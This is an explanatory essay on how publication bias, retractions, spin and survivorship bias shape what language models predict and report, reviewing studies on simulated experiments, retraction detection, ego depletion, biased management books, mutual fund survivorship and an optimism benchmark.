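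Human forecasters also overestimate effects, even though they do not build a sample of invented people and so have no artificially small spread. This is further evidence that low variation is not the only cause.

### What inherited publication bias would predict

Low variation is not the whole cause, but that does not mean publication bias accounts for the rest. A model that had learned the effect sizes in journals, without correcting them, should produce about the published effect when it simulates a published experiment. The models that Cui and colleagues tested produced effects two to three times larger. Inheriting published effect sizes, which are already exaggerated, cannot explain that excess.

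The explanation is more plausible for Hewitt and colleagues' archive. Its studies were preregistered and include unpublished ones, so their effects should be closer to the truth than those in journals, and a reader who took journals at face value would overestimate them. In the DARPA replications, the median published effect was 2.5 times the replicated one, which is not far from the factor of two by which GPT-4 overestimated effects in the archive. But the two figures come from different kinds of study, and people who have never read a psychology journal may also overestimate what a short message can do.

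The null results are harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues took them from published articles, which often report failed tests beside successful ones. Abstracts usually leave out the failed ones, and according to Cui and colleagues, GPT-4's training data typically exclude the full text of articles in subscription journals. A model that had read mostly abstracts might well expect nearly every test to succeed. However, some effects that people did not show may be real but too small for the original sample to detect. Cui and colleagues mention this possibility, since a model answers without fatigue or distraction. They also counted a simulated result as significant in either direction. The rates of 68% to 83% are therefore not rates of false positives. Running the same experiments on much larger samples of people would show how many of the models' effects are real.

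Differences in attention could explain some of the exaggerated differences even if the literature is unbiased. People skim online surveys, and some miss the sentence that distinguishes their version from the other. A model processes the whole text, and the changed sentence is often the most striking part. Cui and colleagues widened this gap in attention in 35.3% of the studies by rewriting prompts when a model ignored an important part of the scenario. The rewriting does not seem to have caused the exaggeration, since GPT-4's effects exceeded the human ones by about as much in studies with the original wording.

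The clearest test would compare how much models overestimate effects in published and never-published studies of the same kind. If the models have inherited publication bias, they should overestimate more in the unpublished studies, because they expect the kind of results that get published. If the cause is low variation or close attention, the overestimate should be roughly the same in both groups. Preregistered archives make this comparison possible, provided that researchers measure how far the forecasts overshoot rather than relying on how well they correlate with the actual results.

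Simulated results could also become part of the written record. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich quoted in taz, fears a degenerative process in which results from synthetic data feed the next round of synthetic data. If models report positive findings for most experiments that found no effect in people, publishing their output as evidence would make the record more one-sided, even if journals printed every simulated study.

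### Why published abstracts make a poor test

Many tests of scientific forecasting use published work because it is easy to collect. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a benchmark called BrainBench, in which test-takers see a published abstract and a copy with altered results, and must pick the original. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, the models were right 81.4% of the time and 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. The neuroscientists averaged 10.1 years' experience, and each judged nine cases. The models were tested on 200 cases written by experts and 100 written by GPT-4. Far stronger models have appeared since 2024, but a higher score would be just as hard to interpret.

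In tests that pair a published result with an altered copy, the correct answer is always the published one. A forecaster can find it by knowing how the brain works, or just by knowing what kinds of results neuroscience journals tend to publish. If the altered copy replaces a clear effect with a null result, a preference for clear effects gives the right answer. That preference helps much less if the two versions report clear effects in opposite directions.

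A forecaster who predicted that every antidepressant trial would succeed would match 94% of the published articles but only 51% of the FDA's judgements on all 74 trials.

The neuroscientists also know what journals publish, so their lower score suggests that the models used something more. That might be knowledge of the brain, a better sense of which results get published, or information about the studies themselves from pretraining. A score on published abstracts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

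An archive that includes unpublished experiments can show whether a model predicts effects or only the kinds of results journals like. A forecaster that relies on journals' preferences should do worse on studies that journals never printed. In Hewitt and colleagues' working paper, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the results of unpublished studies, compared with 0.85 overall. This is good evidence that the predictions reflected some information about how Americans respond to messages. But "unpublished" there means absent from GPT-4's training data, and some of those studies may have been published later. The correlation would also be the same if GPT-4 overestimated every effect by the same proportion.

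### Picking out findings that do not replicate

If a model reflects human behavior more accurately than the journals do, its simulations should not reproduce published findings that are false. Saynova and colleagues tested this on Many Labs 2, a project published in 2018 that repeated 28 psychology experiments, mostly with larger samples than the originals. They used the 14 experiments that consisted only of text, of which nine had replicated with people and five had not. For each version of each experiment, they generated 1,000 answers from each model and checked whether the simulated effect was significant and in the original direction.

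They scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of the findings supported by a model that had replicated, and recall is the proportion of replicable findings that the model supported. All three measures run from 0 to 1. The paper's abstract gives the best F1 scores as 0.77 for Mistral 7B, 0.67 for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and 0.55 for Qwen 2 7B.

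These scores are less impressive when compared with a rule that requires no model. Predicting that all 14 findings would replicate would be right for nine and have perfect recall, which gives an F1 of 0.78. Mistral reached 0.77 on only 11 of the experiments, because the others produced too many unusable answers. Its precision and recall fit a model that supported five of the seven replicable findings and one of the four that had failed. It therefore classified 8 of the 11 correctly, one more than the rule would have.

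At most settings, the models rarely supported findings that had failed to replicate with people, but they also missed many that had replicated. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. When a model gave the same answer every time, no effect could be calculated, and Saynova and colleagues counted the study as a failed replication. That rule is sensible for a tool that must give a result, but it counts the model as having identified a false finding when the model may only have been unable to vary its answers.

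The scores also depended heavily on temperature. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.50 at temperature 0.1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.36 at 1.0. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant effect in one direction into a significant effect in the other. The set has only five failed findings, too few to tell whether one temperature is better or scored higher by chance.

The models may also have been trained on the replication results. Many Labs 2 came out years before any of them, and some of its experiments are famous, including one by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on whether people will travel twenty minutes to save money on a purchase. Saynova and colleagues asked the models to act as participants rather than recall whether a finding had held up, so it is unclear how much this exposure would help. Testing the method on findings whose replications appeared after a model's training would remove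 the doubt. Saynova and colleagues call for a larger sample and propose the simulations only as a way to choose which studies people should repeat.

Their result seems to conflict with that of Cui and colleagues, whose models found significant effects in most cases where people had shown none, but the two groups counted different things. Saynova and colleagues required the effect to point in the original direction and treated identical answers as a failure, while Cui and colleagues accepted either direction and excluded the rare cases with no variation. Saynova and colleagues also had only five failed findings, too few to compare with the roughly 180 nonsignificant main effects in the larger study.

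### Stated chances of success

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 trials a 30% chance of success, about 30 should succeed. Correlations and replication rates don't measure calibration. If a model has learned optimism from publication bias, a calibration test should show directly that its stated chances of success are too high on average.

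Lee's proposed test would use completed clinical trials, which suit forecasting because registries list them before anyone knows the results. The trials would have to finish after the model's training data end, since a model trained on the results would not be forecasting them. The researchers would also have to take the primary outcome from the registry, not from the published articles.

The 200 to 500 trials that Lee suggests would reveal a large error but not a small one. If half of 200 trials succeed, that share has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a model that had learned its expectations from the antidepressant journals and put the average chance at 94% would be clearly wrong. Checking whether trials given a 70% chance succeed 70% of the time requires sorting the forecasts into groups. With five groups of 40 trials, each group's success rate would have a standard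 error of up to 8 points, so an error of 5 points could go unnoticed. With 500 trials, the standard error would be up to 5 points.

Forecasts need more than good calibration to be useful. A model that gave every antidepressant trial a 51% chance would be perfectly calibrated on the 74 trials but could not distinguish a promising drug from a hopeless one. The correlations in Hewitt and colleagues' study measure the ability to make such distinctions, which a model can have even if it is poorly calibrated.

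Asking a model for the probability that a drug will work can also prompt it to recall how often drugs fail, which is widely discussed in print. To test whether the model discounts the literature unprompted, researchers could ask it to design the trial instead. The number of patients and the statistical power it chooses imply an effect size. If the model gives a drug a modest chance of working but plans a trial only large enough to detect a strong effect, it has identified the bias in the literature without correcting for it.

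## Retracted and refuted findings

Some corrections to the scientific record appear in print. A journal may retract an article, withdrawing it because of a problem found after publication. Other researchers may repeat a study, fail to find the effect and publish that result, while the original article stays in its journal unmarked. Unlike the results of the unpublished antidepressant trials, these corrections exist in writing, but a reader has to connect them to the claims they correct.

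A claim and its correction usually appear in separate documents in a language model's training data. Suppose 500 articles, textbooks and news stories repeat a finding and five documents report its retraction. The model learns to predict the text of all 505, and 500 of them treat the finding as fact, even if they all rest on one study. A retraction notice in the training data does not change the documents that repeat the finding. Some researchers have trained models on documents that are themselves labelled as false.

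*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that articles are cited less after retraction but do not stop being cited, and that most of the later citations are positive.

A retraction does not prove a finding false, because journals also retract articles for plagiarism, duplicate publication and breaches of ethics, which can leave the evidence intact. If the authors made up their data, readers should disregard the article and believe what the other evidence supports, without treating the retraction as evidence for the opposite claim.

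### Testing models on retracted papers

Thelwall and colleagues started with 56,705 records, using the scholarly database Scopus and Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions. They selected the papers that had received the most attention in news media, Wikipedia and social media. The final 217 were mostly retracted papers, along with some that journals had corrected or that had drawn serious criticism. In September 2024 they gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without web search, and asked it 30 times to grade the paper's quality on the four-star scale used to assess British universities.

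None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average grade fell between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Timing explains little of this, since only eight papers drew their first serious criticism after the model's training data ended. The researchers did not ask about retraction because "that's not what a user would do", Thelwall told Khedkar in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. The experiment therefore showed that the model did not discount the papers unprompted.

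For two papers, the researchers had accidentally submitted a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and the model gave them average grades of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the minimum. This suggests that the model responded to retractions in its input but did not recall them from its training.

The researchers also extracted 61 claims from retracted papers, excluding papers retracted only for duplication or ethical breaches, and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true. The model called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research in 66% of its answers, and false in 1%. Some of the claims may be true, and there was no comparison set from sound papers, so these figures do not show how often the model was wrong or whether retraction had lowered its confidence. Of the 38 claims the model affirmed at least once, it also called five unproven or untrue at least once, so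 its answers depended partly on chance.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, directly asked three open-weight models, running offline, whether 161 of the same prominent papers had been retracted. All had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of them (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). When a model answered "no", it often explained that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction, as if the question were about the text it was given.

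All three models flagged the same 14 papers, where chance would predict about 0.5, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses. But the models' explanations were usually partly or completely wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to data fabrication, whereas the journal's notice cited the origin of the materials, how the authors had processed the data and doubts about the electrical measurements.

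Thelwall then tested 34,070 sound papers from eight journals. Given the full texts, the models wrongly reported 55 retractions, although nearly half of their replies were missing or in an unusable format. Given only titles and abstracts, they wrongly reported 28 in about 48,800 usable answers. These false reports do not seem to reflect real flaws in the papers. When asked separately whether the same papers contained "clear errors" of method, the models answered yes for most papers in every journal, and Gemma did so for nearly all.

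A "yes" from these models is therefore strong evidence that a paper was retracted, but a "no" is very weak evidence that it wasn't. With titles and abstracts, the three models together answered "yes" for 15% of the retracted papers and 0.06% of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio above 200. They answered "no" for 85% of the retracted papers and almost all of the sound ones, a ratio of 0.85. If a paper had a 10% chance of having been retracted, a "no" would lower that only to about 9%.

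A chatbot's answer that a paper has been retracted is less reliable when sound papers resemble the retracted ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with one of the highest numbers of retractions. Another 50 were sound papers by him, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. They were thus less than three times as likely to flag Boldt's retracted papers as his sound ones. The chatbots had apparently learned that his work was suspect, but not which papers had been retracted.

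### Tools that can search

Searching the web should help, because publishers now usually mark a retracted article clearly on its own page. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most cited retracted articles and five recently retracted ones. For each article, the researchers requested an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article, and asked whether a journal had retracted it and why. A tool passed only if all five answers were right, and vague wording such as "heavily criticized" did not count as reporting a retraction.

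| Tool | Articles with all five answers right (of 15) | Articles included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three tools with no passes were the ones built for scientific research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these search their own databases, which aren't regularly updated from services that record retractions, so the searches can miss retraction notices. They say ChatGPT 5 and Claude search more widely.

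It is unclear how much web search contributed, because nobody ran the same tool with search on and off. ChatGPT 5 did far better than Thelwall's offline models, even on a stricter test, but it is a different model and was tested on different articles, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism. That is perhaps the most publicised retraction in medicine, and a model may well recall it without searching. The scores for topic overviews may also be too high for some tools, since a tool that never found the retracted article scored the same as one that found it and left it out.

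These were free tools in mid-2025, and later versions may check more often. But a request to summarise a topic does not prompt a tool to check for retractions. Chauhan cites a 2025 test in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok drew on 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells when answering questions. Averages over ordinary questions would hide this problem. Chauhan proposes scoring AI research systems by the share of their supporting citations that are either unretracted or flagged as retracted, and estimates that a system citing broadly would often score about 0.998 out of 1 because retractions are rare. The score becomes informative on disputed topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

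### Ego depletion

Checking for retractions would not catch a finding that researchers have refuted but no journal has withdrawn. Ego depletion, the claim that self-control runs down with use, is a well-known example. Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term in 1998. In the typical experiment, some participants first do a task that demands self-control, such as suppressing a habitual response, while others do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that needs self-control. If self-control draws on a limited supply, the first group should do worse on the second task.

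Hundreds of experiments seemed to confirm this. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016), Hagger and Chatzisarantis recall that their early meta-analysis, which pooled 198 tests from 83 studies, found an average effect of 0.62, twice that of the antidepressants in the FDA's data. But when Carter and McCullough reanalysed the same studies, they found strong signs of publication bias. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, a 2024 review, one statistical correction eliminated the effect and slightly reversed its direction.

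A preregistered replication in 2016 pointed the same way. Its 2,141 participants, at 23 laboratories, did an easy or a difficult version of a task with the letter "e" and then a test of reaction times. Drummond and Philipp (2017), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, summarise the effect as trivial and not significantly different from zero. In 2018, *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reported that another large collaboration, Many Labs 3, had also failed to find the effect.

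Defenders replied that the replication had not depleted participants' self-control. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that in Baumeister's original task, participants first got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to override it. The 2016 version had complicated rules but skipped the habit-forming step, so it may have required little self-control. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the results of a second preregistered multi-site project are evidence neither for nor against the effect. Others have given up the theory, including Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who accepted one of his field's highest honours in 2015 for work on willpower and has since written an essay titled *the collapse of ego depletion*.

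The large published effect of ego depletion probably came mainly from selection, and any true effect is probably small or depends on particular tasks. Counting papers makes the effect look real because hundreds of positive experiments outnumber a few failures, but the preregistered projects deserve more weight because they were less affected by selection.

Evidence on what language models say about ego depletion is sparse and old. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) gives one model's answer to a benchmark question about which law of psychology Baumeister's experiments establish. The reference answer is that they establish none, because they do not replicate. The model answered that they show people have a limited amount of willpower. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity as it answered, using a method meant to make its answers more truthful, it answered that the experiments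 establish no law. The model could therefore give the correct answer but did not do so by default, although the adjustment may also have made it more likely to reject the premise of any question. The same method changed only 7 of the 19 answers about psychology from false to true.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but as with wet hair and colds, a task is harder when it does not name the belief. Chauhan imagines a system asked to propose ways of improving self-control. Its search returns the early experiments and the reviews that accepted them, it writes a plausible plan, and an automated reviewer approves the plan because it is well supported by citations, all of them real. Nobody has reported how often current systems would make this mistake.

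### Slanted abstracts and broad summaries

Sometimes the correction is in the same document as the claim. The abstract of a trial that found no significant benefit may still present the treatment favourably, which researchers call spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found spin in about 60% of the abstracts of trials whose main result was not significant.

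Yun and colleagues used 30 abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant main results, along with versions that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove spin. One original breast cancer abstract concluded that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the rewritten version concluded that it was not more effective. Both versions gave the same main result (*p* = 0.43), so a careful reader of either could see that the trial had not shown the treatment to be better.

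Twenty-two models read slanted abstracts and rewritten versions with the slant removed, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. They rated the slanted versions 3.38 points higher on average. Part of this gap reflects different information rather than tone, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes added facts or replaced a favourable subgroup with the overall result. But when clinicians and cancer researchers answered the same question about the same pairs in an earlier study, the gap was only 0.71 points.

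When asked to identify spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Even the models that detected spin more than 80% of the time changed their ratings in response to it more than the experts did. The spin also carried over into summaries that the models wrote for lay readers. Three models that rated those summaries scored the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin.

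Yun and colleagues tried three ways of narrowing the gap.

| What the model was given | Gap in rated benefit |
|---|---|
| The abstract alone | 3.38 |
| The abstract and the model's own earlier verdict on whether it contained spin | 2.59 |
| The abstract and the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| The abstract and an instruction to look for spin before rating the treatment | 1.14 |

Asking the model to look for spin first worked better than telling it the right answer, perhaps because it had to examine the results itself. Some of the improvement may come from general caution. In the published example, looking for spin lowered GPT-4o mini's rating of a slanted abstract from 7 to 4, but also its rating of the neutral version from 3 to 2.

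In a larger set of 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, the starting gap was 1.99. Giving the correct verdict reduced it to 1.05, while giving the model's own verdict made no difference. The instruction to look first helped less than it had with the cancer trials. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions in this set and may have left some of the slant in. The models were all from 2024 or earlier.

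Summaries can also omit the limits a paper places on its claims. If a drug reduced pain in a trial of 60 older women, "the drug reduces pain" is a broader claim than the trial supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, analysed 4,900 summaries of scientific texts for this kind of change. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in summaries written by models as in those written by people. News coverage reported this as "five times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. If people overgeneralised in 10% of their summaries, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that models did so in 35% of theirs.

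Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that models told to be accurate were twice as likely to overgeneralise as those asked for a simple summary. In the spin experiments, by contrast, an instruction helped. One plausible reason is that "look for spin" tells the model to compare the results with the conclusion, whereas "be accurate" does not tell it which qualifications to keep.

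### Well-known corrections

One reply to these findings is that models know the corrections that matter, because the famous ones appear often in print. Popular psychology provides good evidence for this. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that models do better than people with such myths. In an earlier study, 829 people believed 43% of the 50 myths in a well-known book on the subject. If this view is right, models should fail mostly where corrections are few.

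The retraction tests are partly consistent with this. GPT-4o mini consistently doubted only five of the 61 retracted claims, and three of those concerned COVID-19, including claims about ivermectin and face masks. A great deal of corrective writing had been published on those subjects, though OpenAI may also have trained the model to be careful about them. Fourteen papers were recognised by all three offline models, as one would expect if a few retractions had become famous.

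But people who know a famous paper may not know that it was retracted. The 161 papers in Thelwall's study were among the most publicised retracted papers, and the models still missed more than 80% of them. Among the 217 papers in the earlier test, those that had attracted more attention did not receive noticeably lower grades (correlation −0.06). This is weak evidence, because all of these papers were prominent and the attention may have come before the retractions.

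The way a correction is written may matter as much as how often it appears. A book that debunks psychological myths states each myth and refutes it on the same page, so a model learns the claim and the correction together. A retraction notice is about an article, and may not restate the article's claim. One of the 61 claims was that an extinct species, *Acinonyx kurteni*, is the earliest known cheetah. The only evidence for the species is a single fossil that experts accept was forged. GPT-4o mini still affirmed the claim, although the journal retracted the article in 2012, more than a decade before the model's training data ended.

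## Success stories and the failures that left no account

Researchers who refute a finding usually publish the refutation somewhere, but often nobody writes about a business that fails. Management books rarely devote a chapter to a company that went under, even if it did the same things as the companies they feature.

Companies learn by watching other companies, but they can watch only those still in business, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of these. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the organizational behaviour researcher Jerker Denrell argues that a risky practice can therefore look like a cause of success even if it makes no difference to performance across all the companies that tried it. Such practices include acting on poor information and concentrating resources instead of spreading them.

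Denrell told Krakovsky (2004), who covered his work in an article for Stanford's business school, that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought a founder would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, because someone who gives up early or cannot persuade investors never gets far enough to lose much money.

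### How a losing strategy reaches the top

A practice can be the most common one among the top performers even if it lowers the average return. Suppose 1,000 firms start up, half of them cautious and half bold. Every cautious firm earns 8% a year on its capital. Every bold firm stakes everything on one product, and one in five earns 40% while the rest lose 10%, so the average bold firm earns 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10, or 0%.

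| | Cautious firms | Bold firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Average return, all firms | 8% | 0% |
| Firms in the top tenth | 0 | 100 |
| Firms still open after 300 of the losing firms close | 500 | 200 |
| Average return, firms still open | 8% | 15% |

An author who interviews the top 100 firms will find that all of them staked everything on one product. A founder who copies them gives up a guaranteed 8% return for an 80% chance of a loss. Including ordinary firms does not solve the problem once the failed firms have closed, because the surviving firms that bet on one product earn almost twice as much as the cautious ones.

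The result also holds when outcomes are less extreme. If returns follow bell curves, with an average of 8% and a standard deviation of 5 points for cautious firms, and an average of 4% and a standard deviation of 20 points for bold ones, about 98 of the top 100 firms are bold.

To correct for the missing firms, a reader needs to know how many firms started out bold, a number that a book about the winners does not contain. Dividing the 100 winners by the 500 bold firms gives the true 20% chance of success.

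### Three bestsellers

*Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) examines the methods of three of the best-known management books. For one of them, *In Search of Excellence* (1982), Tom Peters and Robert Waterman picked 43 outstanding American companies and identified eight practices they seemed to share, such as "staying close to the customer". Peters and Waterman had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether worse companies did the same. Over the next five years, only a third of the 43 grew faster than the stock market. Profitability fell at 30 of the 35 companies with available data.

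Jim Collins and Jerry Porras tried to avoid this mistake in *Built to Last* (1994). They noted that someone who studied only successful companies might conclude that all such companies have buildings. So they paired each of their 18 "visionary" companies with one of similar age in the same industry, such as Boeing with McDonnell Douglas. But they deliberately chose comparison companies that had performed well, so their sample still contained no failures. A practice that is more common in excellent companies than in good ones may be just as common in companies that collapsed, as boldness is in the example above. More than half of the 18 companies did worse than the market over the next five years.

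For *Good to Great* (2001), Collins searched 1,435 large companies for those with 15 years of average stock returns followed by 15 years of returns well above average. He found 11 and compared each with another company from its industry. He concluded that greatness was "largely a matter of conscious choice". His sample could show what the 11 had in common, but a company that made the same choices and went bankrupt would not have been among them.

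Some decline after such books is to be expected, because the companies are chosen for exceptional results, which, like published effects, are usually partly due to luck. Rosenzweig accepts this but thinks the declines were too fast and too widespread for the books to have really explained the companies' success.

His main criticism concerns what he calls the halo effect. People who know that a company is doing well describe its leaders as visionary and its culture as strong, and describe the same company as complacent once profits fall. In 2005, *Fortune* magazine ranked the computer maker Dell first among the world's most admired companies. Two years later its performance had slumped, and commentators blamed complacency and hubris, although Dell had been expanding into printers, televisions and storage. The psychologist Barry Staw produced the effect in an experiment by telling some groups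 that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, when all had done about equally well. Members of the groups that were told they had done well remembered more cohesion and better communication.

All three books relied heavily on press articles and interviews with managers who knew how things had turned out. Adding the missing failures would not correct this bias, because accounts of failed companies would be distorted too. Denrell similarly observes that people call a decision visionary if it succeeds and reckless if it fails. Some facts are not subject to this halo effect because they are in public records, such as how often a company changed its top managers or how many shares its directors owned.

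### Failures that nobody suppressed

Drug companies knew the results of the antidepressant trials that were never published, but when a restaurant closes, there is usually no study of why, and the owner has little reason to write about what went wrong. Journalists could therefore honestly report every business story they came across and still present mostly successes.

The usual remedies for publication bias are hard to apply to business success stories. Governments register new companies, much as the FDA registers drug trials, so a reader can often find out what share of them close. But a company register does not record whether the founder was persistent, ignored the sceptics or staked everything on one product. Readers can therefore use a register to correct an inflated estimate of how often businesses succeed, but not a false belief about why they succeed.

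### Funds that closed

Investment funds are an exception, because they publish their returns while they are open. Researchers can therefore include closed funds in their data and measure how much leaving them out changes the results. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues did this in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) for American funds that invested in a broad range of shares between 1962 and 1995. Of the 2,071 funds they found, 725 had disappeared by the end of the period, mostly by merging with another fund or selling off their assets.

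A database of current funds omits those 725. One commercial product, Morningstar's OnDisc, reported returns going back to 1976, but only for funds that still existed. Carhart and colleagues imitated such databases by assembling samples that covered periods of different lengths, keeping only the funds that had survived to the end of each period. They then compared the survivors' average returns with those of all funds, after adjusting for each fund's investment objective.

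| Length of sample | Survivors only | All funds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66 |
| 20 years | 1.02% | 0.08% | 0.94 |
| 34 years | 1.30% | 0.24% | 1.06 |

The returns are annual, and the differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding. The differences grow with the length of the sample because funds tend to disappear after several poor years, not just one. A one-year sample lacks only the funds that closed at the end of that year, while a 34-year sample also lacks the early returns of every fund that closed later. An extra 1.06 points a year would compound to a gain of about 43% over 34 years, which no investor who picked funds at random at the start would have received.

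Even this correction is incomplete. Carhart and colleagues found no returns for 53 of the closed funds, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source. Since closed funds did about 4% a year worse than survivors, the true difference is probably somewhat larger than the study measured.

Other estimates of survivorship bias are similar. Carhart's *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (1997), an earlier draft of the paper, cites estimates of 1.4 points a year by Malkiel and 0.8 points by Brown and Goetzmann, each from a different set of funds. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* reports that from 1991 to 2020 the median surviving fund earned 0.84% a year less than its market exposure would predict, while the median for all funds was 1.44% less than predicted. Dimensional is a fund company, but its estimate, the 0.60-point difference, is lower than most of the academic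 ones.

Leaving out the closed funds can also make an effect look weaker. Carhart and colleagues tested whether funds that did well in one period also did well in the next, and found weaker evidence of this among survivors than in the full sample. Funds that lose money repeatedly are the most likely to close, while those that recover after a bad period remain among the survivors, so performance looks less consistent than it was.

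Adding the closed funds back gives the right answer about what investors earned, but it understates the managers' skill. Linnainmaa's *Reverse Survivorship Bias* (2010) points out that some funds closed because they were unlucky, so their short records make their managers look worse than they were. He estimates that this lowers average measured skill by about 1% a year, although most managers still fall short after he corrects for it.

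Carhart and colleagues also tried a standard statistical method for correcting a survivors-only sample, which models each fund's chance of surviving. They warn that the correction may be seriously wrong if that model is wrong. Collecting the missing returns was more reliable, but few other fields have such complete records of failure.

### Readers who know that the examples are selected

*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports a large preregistered experiment in which participants saw examples of successful firms. The founders in the examples had either all graduated from college or all dropped out. Participants then bet on a new firm, with incentives to bet according to their real beliefs. They acknowledged that the examples were biased, but an article of the same title from the engineering school of one of the researchers (Johnson,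 2022) reports that such awareness may not stop survivorship bias from affecting people's decisions.

These participants could identify the distortion but did not fully correct for it. The same may be true of language models, whose training data includes both the success stories and many warnings that most new businesses fail.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 100

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) test whether language models favour good outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios with no stated odds, ten of them about business. In one, a neighbourhood clothing shop is deciding whether to sell online. The owner has basic computer skills, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The model estimates the probability that the online shop becomes profitable and, in a separate request, the probability that it does not.

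A model's estimates of the chances of success and failure should add up to 100%. If it puts success at 60% and failure at 50%, the second estimate implies a 50% chance of success, 10 points lower than its direct estimate. Cho and Koshiyama subtract the implied figure from the direct one, average the differences over all the scenarios and call a positive score optimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

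However, the score does not show which outcome a model favours. Success minus (100 − failure) equals the sum of the two answers minus 100, so swapping the answers doesn't change the score. A model that put success at 50% and failure at 60% would also score 10 and count as optimistic, while one that put success at 90% and failure at 10% in every scenario would score zero. The model in the paper's abstract puts a startup's success at 70% and its failure at 15%, so it scores −15 and counts as pessimistic, although most people would call its forecast hopeful.

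Cho and Koshiyama report average answers separately for each of six models, which allows a better comparison. The last column below scales each pair of averages to add up to 100%.

| Model | Success | Failure | Score | Success, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
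| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Three of the five models with positive scores gave failure a higher average probability than success, and scored positive because they overrated whichever outcome the question named. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both probabilities, but still count the model as optimistic. The scaled figures differ little between models. Nobody can tell whether they are too high, because the scenarios are invented and have no true success rates.

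The lean disappeared in 15 further items that stated or implied the base rate, such as an admissions process that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model gave the right figure, and each model's two answers added up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion arises when a model has to construct a probability instead of reading it from the text. But these items, which included dice and playing cards, were much simpler than the main scenarios, so they do not show how a model would combine a base rate with details about a particular shop.

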